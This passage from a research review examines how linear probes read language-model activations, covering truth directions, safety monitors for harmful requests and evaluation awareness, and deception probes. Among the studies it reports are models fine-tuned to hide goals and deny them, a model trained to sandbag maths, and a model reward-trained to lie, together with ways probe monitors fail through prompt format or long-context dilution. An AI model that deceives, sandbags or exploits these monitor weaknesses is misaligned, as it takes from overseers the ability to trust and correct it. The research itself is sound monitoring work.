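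The paraphrase test may also have used copies with different fine-tuning settings, because Zolfaghari lost access to the original computing environment. That could explain why the probes failed on paraphrases but not on MMLU, which has entirely different questions. In four of the five models, the same kind of probe had transferred to MMLU with an AUC above 0.99. A direction tied to the exact wording of the training questions should have failed there too, but a change in the fine-tuned copies would affect only the paraphrase test. The result is therefore poor evidence that truth directions fail on paraphrases, though it does give a good reason to test them.

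### Finding truth without labels

Labelled statements are unavailable for questions that nobody can answer, which is one reason to look for truth without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. The researcher supplies pairs of opposite statements without indicating which is true, and the method looks for a probe whose scores p⁺ and p⁻ for the two halves satisfy two conditions:

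p⁺ + p⁻ ≈ 1, with neither score close to 0.5

Truth satisfies both conditions, but other features can too. Suppose each question comes with the answers "yes" and "no", and half of the questions end with an irrelevant word. A probe could give "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0 when the word is present, and do the reverse when it is absent. Every pair would satisfy the conditions perfectly, but the scores would indicate only whether the word was present. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that, in practice, adding irrelevant text to the prompts changed what the method found.

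A word that occurred equally often with true and false answers would not help a supervised probe tell them apart. Unsupervised methods have no labels to rule the word out, so they may pick up whichever difference within the pairs is most prominent.

### When a conversation changes what counts as factual

Longer contexts can reverse even a supervised truth direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and trained a probe on the vector at "Yes" or "No". They then added up how much higher the factual answers scored than the non-factual ones:

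margin = Σ over questions [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 4 and the non-factual answer scores −3, that question adds 7 to the margin. A negative total means the probe mostly ranks non-factual answers higher.

In a first test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, even for basic science questions. The direction had evidently tracked which answer was appropriate in the conversation, which is normally the factual one. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore included opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data, so that the probe had to identify the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

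They then used scripts of two conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed as well, as these percentages of correct answers show:

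| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | Not tested | 0 |

Whether this is instability depends on what the direction represents. If it represents factual truth, the probe is not robust, because a conversation cannot change whether chakras have spiritual power and so should not change the probe's result.

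But a language model must also track who is speaking and what that speaker would say. If the direction represents what the current character believes, it should change when the character changes. Training on opposite day would not rule this out, because someone playing that game still believes the facts while stating their opposites, whereas the character in the chakra conversation believes the false claims it makes.

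Several results favour this second interpretation. When the script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Replaying a conversation written by another model changed the representations about as much as a conversation with Gemma itself. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, despite its many false claims. The model had told that story at the user's request and had not taken on a role in which the claims were true. Lampinen and colleagues likewise attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in the model's underlying knowledge.

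Some sensitivity to context is necessary. After reading that a meeting has moved from Paris to Lyon, a model should no longer treat "The meeting is in Paris" as true. Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise can change a truth probe's output on the statement that follows. Before counting such a change as an error, a researcher has to establish that the premise should not have affected the output.

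The chakra result is still a failure for anyone using the probe to detect falsehoods, because the probe would rate the false claims as factual in the same conversation where the model had started making them. Contrast-consistent search was no safer, since it usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation and was not consistently reliable even on general facts.

The effect was somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B and nearly absent in the 4B version. Larger models tend to represent truth more consistently across negation, but in the Gemma 3 family they also adapted more to the role a conversation gave them.

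## Do safety probes detect the property or the format of the prompt?

Some probes now serve as safety monitors. They reuse activations that the model has already computed, so running them takes very little compute. Google uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

Researchers also treat a probe's accuracy as evidence about the model. They presume that a model represents harmfulness if a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that it can detect when it is being tested if a probe can separate test questions from ordinary use. They call this second ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when tested, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

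Both inferences fail if the probe has only learned what the prompts look like. Harmful examples usually come from different datasets than harmless ones, and benchmark questions have a layout that people rarely use in chat.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, using the final layer's vector at the last token of each prompt. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of ordinary prompts. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98 percent accurate.

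A naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short word sequences without using a language model, scored between 84 and 100 percent on the same task, mostly above 95. The probes could therefore have passed the test by relying on vocabulary, though this result doesn't prove that they did.

To separate content from form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the prompt's grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts.

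"Accuracy" on the rewritten prompts means the share that the probe labels benign, since all of them are harmless. One of the paper's captions wrongly states that accuracy stayed high after the first rewrite. In fact it fell to between 8 and 37 percent, because the probes still labelled most of the prompts malicious. It rose to between 83 and 100 percent once the phrasing changed as well. These are the percentages that the probes wrongly labelled malicious, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the benign training data:

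| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

Single words also triggered false positives. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

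The first rewrite may exaggerate the influence of phrasing. All the HarmBench scores are multiples of 0.5, which fits testing on the full set of 200 prompts but not on a held-out fifth of it. So the probes had apparently been trained on the malicious originals of most of the rewritten prompts. A probe might flag "How to make a bread" because it nearly matches one training example, rather than because malicious prompts in general are phrased that way.

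The experiment also didn't test harmful content in new phrasing, so the high scores in the last step could mean either that the probes recognised harmless content or that they label anything unfamiliar as benign. Results on other datasets suggest the second explanation. Probes trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions flagged at most 7.5 percent of HarmBench's malicious prompts. However, this accuracy was measured at one threshold, so it doesn't show whether those prompts still scored higher than most harmless ones.

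The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was safe. Three models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time on each of two benign and two malicious datasets, including HarmBench. The models could evidently recognise harm that the probes missed. But the question may lead a model to make a judgement that it does not make when it only reads a request, so the probes' input vectors may have contained less information about harm.

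### Training on more datasets

If narrow training data caused the failure, broader data should help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 17 datasets and tested a probe on each one after training it on the other 16. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes detected 91 percent of AdvBench prompts and 43 percent of HarmBench prompts. With the same model, the narrowly trained probes of Wang and colleagues had detected 15 to 42 percent of AdvBench prompts and 8 to 29 percent of HarmBench prompts.

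Fomin found that ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test data, overstated probe performance. The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 on held-out datasets. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could predict their labels by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89 percent of the time.

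Removing the directions that best identified the datasets made the harm probe slightly worse on new data, so those directions seem to carry some information about harm too. None of the seven standard corrections that Fomin tried closed the gap.

Accuracy also varies widely between datasets, which the average does not show. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), which used 29 datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01 under cross-validation but 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets.

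### Crossing evaluation with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) includes all four combinations of context (evaluation or ordinary deployment) and format (benchmark or casual message).

The standard probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests, as in earlier work. In those two groups, format predicts the label perfectly. A second probe trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation", at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

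| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests rewritten as test questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |

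To measure the effect of context, compare evaluation with deployment separately within each format and average the two differences. For the standard probe this gives

context: ½ [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] ≈ 2 points

The effect of format is the average difference between benchmark and casual prompts within each context:

format: ½ [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] ≈ 97 points

For the second probe, the same calculation gives about 96 points for context and 3 for format. Anyone who tested the standard probe only on the first and last groups would have found it almost perfect and could not have told whether it had learned context or format.

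Length does not explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups used to train the standard probe. Formal language does not explain it either, because the probe almost never classified user requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone but without a test layout.

It is less clear, though, that the standard probe was wrong. Devbunova labelled prompts by their source, which the text may not reveal. The first line of a MuTual dialogue reads like ordinary conversation, so a careful human reader would have little reason to suspect a test. The same reader might well take a request rewritten with four answer options for a test. Format is evidence about context, so a model that was aware of evaluations would probably use it. The experiment shows that the standard probe cannot distinguish this awareness from recognition of a layout.

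### Did the second probe learn the sources?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) credits the design with recovering "a genuine context signal" because the second probe succeeded. But that probe was trained on 80 percent of the prompts from four sources and tested on the remaining 20 percent. It could have scored well by learning to put benchmark questions and MuTual lines in one class and the two kinds of ShareGPT prompt in the other.

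A linear probe can label both evaluation groups correctly without any general notion of evaluation. If one feature of the activation vector is high for exam topics and another is high for scraps of everyday dialogue, a probe can add the two. Fomin's classifier shows that activations can identify far more than four sources. The perfect score on MuTual also suggests that the probe relies on such features, because MuTual's lines contain so little evidence of a test.

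Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to evaluate models. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation", and Devbunova concludes that such probes should not be used as general safety monitors. The result also counts against the claim that the second probe had learned to recognise evaluations, although these prompts resemble requests from malicious users, and the probe was trained on examples that tested ability rather than safety.

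A simple control would regroup the same four sources arbitrarily, for example by putting benchmark questions with ordinary requests and MuTual lines with rewritten requests. If a probe learned that grouping equally well, its success on the original grouping would not be evidence of a context signal. A better test would use new sources for all four combinations.

### Two labels that agree during training

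A study of deception makes the role of the training data clearer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model receives a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival:

| Speaker | Secret value | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the secret value and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whichever one it is meant to detect. For rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of a for the secret value has an AUC of 1 − a for the required answer.

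Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it always lied to rivals. The final-layer activations still encoded the secret value when the speaker was a rival, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000. A probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own could suggest that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so removing the ambiguity may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe could have read a copy that the model carried forward. A harder version used an instructed model instead of a reward-trained one and required it to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both speakers performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. When it was trained on two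 wordings of this task and tested on two others, its AUC was still 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward. Devbunova's second probe has not yet passed a comparable test on new evaluation prompts.

The same ambiguity makes truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. When two properties always occur together in the training data, the probe may track the wrong one even if the model represents both. The evidence that the representation encodes the intended property is strong in Jayabahu's game, moderate for harmful requests and weak for evaluation awareness.

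### Do matched pairs solve the problem?

Matched pairs are another way to keep format from predicting the label. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a mass-mean probe from 16 pairs such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then tested whether the probe could distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in WildChat. Its AUC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models.

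Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the pairs are matched. This is reasonable, but their test cannot confirm it, because MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length. Random directions performed at chance, so not just any direction separates the two sets, but a direction that tracked style or length would also beat random ones.

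When Heidari and colleagues averaged scores over all the tokens in a prompt, the middle layers of the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron had an AUC of about 0.3 on MASK. A threshold and orientation set on two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, gave the wrong answers there. This is a reason to doubt that the direction represents being tested, because such a direction should not place some benchmarks on the evaluation side and another on the side of ordinary use.

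Noël ran a stricter control on another set of matched pairs, from an earlier study. The original direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ within n pairs. The control randomly reverses some of the differences:

d = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1

The random signs should largely cancel any difference related to evaluation that all the pairs share, but the direction still comes from the same prompts. Noël's score was the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 at any layer. The control directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts.

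An AUC of 0.7 is 0.2 on this scale, so the weakest results of Heidari and colleagues might not clearly exceed those of such a control. The comparison is only suggestive because the test data differ.

The test set was part of the problem in the studies Noël examined, because a classifier that saw only which words occurred in each prompt separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993. The wording of the pairs also affected conclusions about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score went from +0.94 to −0.82 when the description of ordinary use changed and the description of evaluation stayed the same.

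Matched pairs remove some confounds from training, but researchers also need matched test data and several wordings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) still builds its directions from the same 16 pairs.

### New domains and new kinds of lie

Deception probes often transfer across subjects, but this is weak evidence that they detect deception if the lies and the honest answers come from differently formatted prompts. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) detected lies about the other two perfectly. But every lie came from a prompt proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than deception.

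Probes also do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of truth transferred well across those types in Llama 3.3 70B but missed sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together did well on all of them. This shows that a shared direction exists, but not that it would work for a type absent from training.

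A probe's performance can depend more on the instructions used to produce its training examples than on the examples themselves. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. The paper recommends separate probes for different kinds of deception.

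A high-stakes probe detects a broader category of conversations, those that could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained theirs on conversations written by GPT-4o. The first attempts relied too heavily on certain words, so the researchers varied the situations, tone, length and language. They also removed examples that a word-based classifier could identify from words like "minor" or "trivial".

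The resulting probes transferred well to six outside datasets, including medical dialogues and conversations with tool use. Their average AUC was comparable to that of medium-sized language models fine-tuned for the task. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes could have learned some of its labelling biases, but manual checks largely agreed with its labels.

A probe with a good AUC can still make many errors as a monitor. At a threshold that flags 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, it would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using probes as a first filter before a check that takes more compute.

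### Long prompts

Probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones, as Kramár and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One cause is the way a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score +4, and every other token scores −1. The average scores are:

100 tokens in total: (50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 1.5

10,000 tokens in total: (50 × 4 − 9,950 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.98

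With a threshold of zero, the probe detects the passage in the short prompt but misses it in the long one, even though the model represents the passage with the same vectors in both. The method of averaging causes this miss.

Kramár and colleagues did better with a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so that surrounding text cannot dilute the signal. It handled long prompts without being trained on them, which would have taken much more compute. Broader generalisation, for example to conversations with several turns, also required varied training data.

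### The same denial, true and false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that a deception probe can detect more than the prompt's format. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, balanced between honest and deceptive examples and controlled for length and number of messages. The training transcripts nearly always contained enough information to expose the falsehood.

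They then tested the probes on falsehoods that could not be identified from the text alone. They used versions of Qwen3.6 27B that had been fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

Fine-tuning leaves traces in a model, so two models can differ for reasons other than honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also compared true and false denials within each model, where these traces are the same for both. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. The questions in this comparison name different goals, so their wording could help the probe. Wording cannot explain the result with two models, so each test rules out an explanation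 that the other leaves open.

The probes also worked on much longer material, with a best AUC of 0.987 on transcripts of agents that secretly carried out a second task. The probes read the model's vectors after a follow-up question about its conduct. The wording of that question changed the AUC by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5 2B but by no more than 0.06 in versions with at least 9 billion parameters.

The remaining model, which had learned to do badly at maths on purpose, was an exception, with an AUC of only 0.63 for its denials. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without one the model may not have believed it had the goal. If so, its denials were not lies and the probe made no mistake. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same concern about lie-detector tests in general, since models trained to have a secret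 may not hold the beliefs that researchers assign to them.

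## Does a probe's result show that the model computes or uses the information?

Even a probe that works on every kind of prompt shows only that a classifier can recover a property from the model's vectors. The model may not use that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a representation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. This may partly explain why syntax probe scores do not predict how well models handle grammar.

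### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built tasks for which a property was useless and checked whether probes could still find it. They began with natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and representing it could not help the model.

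For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both models for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. They repeated the experiment with grammatical number, keeping only singular subjects. These are some of the probes' accuracy scores, in percent, where guessing would give 50:

| Model | Tense: ordinary training | Tense: past only | Subject number: ordinary training | Subject number: singular only |
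|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| LSTM, average of its states | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 |

The probes did almost as well when the property was useless. They had not memorised individual words, because their training and test sentences shared none of the words that revealed the answer.

Much of the information came from the models' initial GloVe word vectors. With random initial vectors, the simplest model's tense score fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent. The lower score was still above chance, and it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

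One objection is that training only on past-tense sentences creates no pressure on a model to represent tense, but also none to discard it. In the same paper, the researchers addressed this objection with an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, so its presence varied throughout training but never helped with the task. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although networks with smaller representations retained less information about it.

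The study used small networks, so it does not show how much unused information a large language model contains. But it does show that a probe's accuracy is not enough to infer what a model uses. Ravichander and colleagues suggested that a negative result could be more meaningful than a positive one, and that researchers should try intervening on representations.

### Erasing grammatical number

In an intervention, researchers change a representation and check whether the model's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) do this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing a property. They train a linear probe with direction θ and remove the part of every vector h that lies along θ, using the same subtraction as Li and Kim. If h is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 1), then θ·h is 4 and ‖θ‖² is 2, so they subtract twice θ, which is (2, 2). The result is (1, −1), whose product with θ is zero. After the subtraction,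 every vector's product with θ is zero, so the probe can no longer tell the vectors apart. Other directions may still carry the property, so they train a new probe and repeat until no linear probe does better than always predicting the most common label.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied this method to subject–verb agreement in BERT. They chose agreement because it requires information about number. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go".

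BERT relies on separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. Probing accuracy alone could suggest a single encoding, because probes could read number almost perfectly from both kinds of word at every layer, and one probe trained on both worked just as well. But erasing number from the subject reduced agreement accuracy only when the researchers used directions learned from nouns, not from verbs. At the gap, directions learned from nouns had little effect.

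This comparison also checks whether any erasure would damage the model. Removing directions learned from the wrong kind of word did little harm, so the loss of accuracy came from removing specific information. As a further control, Lasri and colleagues removed random directions.

The effect also depended on the layer. Erasing number from the subject hurt performance only up to layer 8 of 12, and erasing it at the gap where the verb belongs hurt performance only after layer 9. By then, number had evidently passed from the subject to the gap. Most of this information moved indirectly, since blocking attention from the gap to the subject reduced accuracy by only about 10 points, while blocking all words from attending to the subject reduced it by up to 40.

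### Information that BERT barely uses

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties by measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word after they had erased each one. These are three of them, in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
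| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Erasing information about where phrases start did not hurt BERT's performance, even though a probe could identify phrase starts far more accurately than always guessing the more common label, which is right 59 percent of the time. Across all six properties, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasing the property hurt performance.

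Six properties are too few to establish much about a correlation, and the damage also depends on how many directions the method removes. To erase grammatical relations, the method removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm, so the low score in the last row is poor evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular.

These results also come from a test in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly after all.

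### How precise is an intervention?

An intervention can leave part of the property in place, or it can damage other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems with separate probes. They call a method complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else.) They combine the two scores:

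reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

where C is completeness and S is selectivity. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of zero, so its reliability is zero. A method with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

In tests on BERT's verb agreement, no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that erase a property did much worse than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. If erasure leaves some of the information in place, finding no effect is weak evidence that the model does not use the property. This matters less for the study of grammatical number, which found clear harm and showed that the harm depended on the right directions.

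Interventions on larger models also distinguish what a probe detects from what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B after telling the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly small changes to it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

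Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. The figure was 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones. Part of this gap comes from the method, since the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the output. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller (12.2 against 8.5 percent).

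*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could decode many puzzle features from the network's activations, but the probes' directions had no special influence on the network's solutions.

### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. The probe may be too simple to find it, but Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, also found a kind of false negative that more complex probes did not fix.

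Merin fixed the decision rules for most of the experiments before running them. The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models and two Ouro models, which run the same layers up to four times. Each prompt contained a school maths question, and the probes read the vector at the last token, just before the answer. The probes had a very simple target, the last digit of one number in the question.

Merin took 77 questions and varied one or two numbers in each, which gave 137 groups of ten prompts. The prompts in a group differed only in the last digit of one number, which ran from 0 to 9. For each group, Merin recorded the ten vectors and subtracted their average from each one. This cancels everything the ten prompts share, much as a mass-mean probe cancels the shared content of matched pairs. Merin then trained a probe on the remainders for some questions and tested whether it could identify the digit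 from the remainders for others.

Merin calls this a minimal-pair probe and compared it with an ordinary probe, which receives one vector at a time. These are their accuracy scores, with ranges over layers or loops. Guessing would give 0.10:

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe | Best ordinary probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
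| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

For the last three models, the minimal-pair probe averaged 0.79 to 0.88. The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer Merin tested in that model exceeded 0.29.

### How a small signal gets lost

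An invented example shows how a digit can be present but hard to read. Suppose one entry of the vector is a number that depends on the question, minus 1 if the digit is 3 and plus 1 if it is 7:

| Question about | With a 3 | With a 7 | Average | 3 minus average | 7 minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 39 | 41 | 40 | −1 | +1 |
| Trains | −26 | −24 | −25 | −1 | +1 |
| Apples | 11 | 13 | 12 | −1 | +1 |

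No threshold separates the original values for 3 (39, −26 and 11) from those for 7 (41, −24 and 13), because the differences between questions are far larger than the effect of the digit. After subtraction, a threshold at zero separates the two digits for all three questions and would also do so for new ones.

A single new prompt with the value 18 could be a 7 in a question whose average is 17 or a 3 in a question whose average is 19, and there is no way to tell which without other versions of the same question. The minimal-pair probe has the same limitation, so it can show that the digit is present but cannot decode it from a new prompt. However, Merin found that subtracting one other version of the question, instead of the average of all ten, still gave an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.90.

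Real vectors have many entries, so an ordinary probe can learn to cancel some of the differences between questions. But new questions moved the vectors in directions that the training questions had not. When the questions were nearly identical, as in "What is 247 plus 580?", the ordinary probe read both numbers with at least 0.96 accuracy.

A small non-linear probe did no better than the linear one, which suggests that the code for the digit was not too complex for the linear probe to read. Instead, the change in the vector was small. When Merin replaced the digit with one of ten random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vector changed more and the linear probe identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74.

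These results undermine the suggestion that negative probing results are more meaningful than positive ones, at least when a probe has to generalise to new questions. More training data might narrow the gap further, since the accuracy of some ordinary probes was still rising.

### Traces of irrelevant inputs

Merin also added a sentence that could not affect the answer, such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches." In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the last digit of the irrelevant number with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. When Merin instead varied the colour of the benches, the probe read the colour word with an accuracy of at least 0.99. Changing the irrelevant digit changed the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6 percent of groups. The probe was therefore reading a copy of the input rather than an emerging answer.

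A probe can add numbers itself, which creates a problem for studies that use probes to look for intermediate results. Suppose one entry of a vector holds 30 and another holds 13. A probe that gives both entries a weight of 1 outputs 43, even though the model has not added them. A successful probe for a sum may therefore show only that the model has kept both numbers.

### Testing for a computed value

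Merin's protocol tries to rule out such explanations one at a time. The main example is a type of problem whose answer is a + b − c. In one instance, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and then uses 13, which leaves 47. The model never writes the intermediate result a + b, which is 60 here, so the question is whether the model computes that sum internally.

To rule out that a probe is only reading copies of the input digits, Merin probes for the remainder when a + b is divided by 5, which a weighted sum of a and b does not give directly. A second probe receives only the original digits, and its accuracy is the baseline that copies alone could reach. Only accuracy above this baseline counts as evidence that the model computes the remainder.

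This shows that the model has combined the numbers, but not how. In simple addition problems, just before the answer, the probe for the remainder of a + b beat its baseline by 0.37, but the probe for the remainder of a − b beat its own by 0.46, although the problems did not involve subtraction. A general mixture of the inputs can make many combinations readable at once.

Merin therefore swaps the operation. Each problem has a twin in which someone takes b stickers from Maya instead of giving her b more. If the model computes the intermediate result, its vectors should favour a + b in the original and a − b in the twin. After removing what copies of the inputs and the answer can explain, Merin calculates the share of the remaining variance that each combination explains:

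D₊ = share(a + b) − share(a − b), on addition problems

D₋ = share(a − b) − share(a + b), on subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, a + b explained 0.006 and a − b explained 0.004 on addition problems. On subtraction problems, a + b explained 0.001 and a − b explained 0.008. This gives

D₊ = 0.002, D₋ = 0.007 and I = 0.0045

If the model simply favoured differences in every problem, D₊ would fall and D₋ would rise by the same amount, leaving I unchanged.

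To decide whether I is large enough, Merin divides it by the average share of the needed combination, which is (0.006 + 0.008) / 2 = 0.007. The ratio is about 0.63, or 0.64 if calculated from the rounded figures. To set a threshold, Merin calculated the same ratio for 420 sets of artificial vectors that contained copies and mixtures of the inputs but no separate code for the intermediate result. The highest ratio was 0.19, so Merin set the threshold at 0.30. None of 420 new sets exceeded it.

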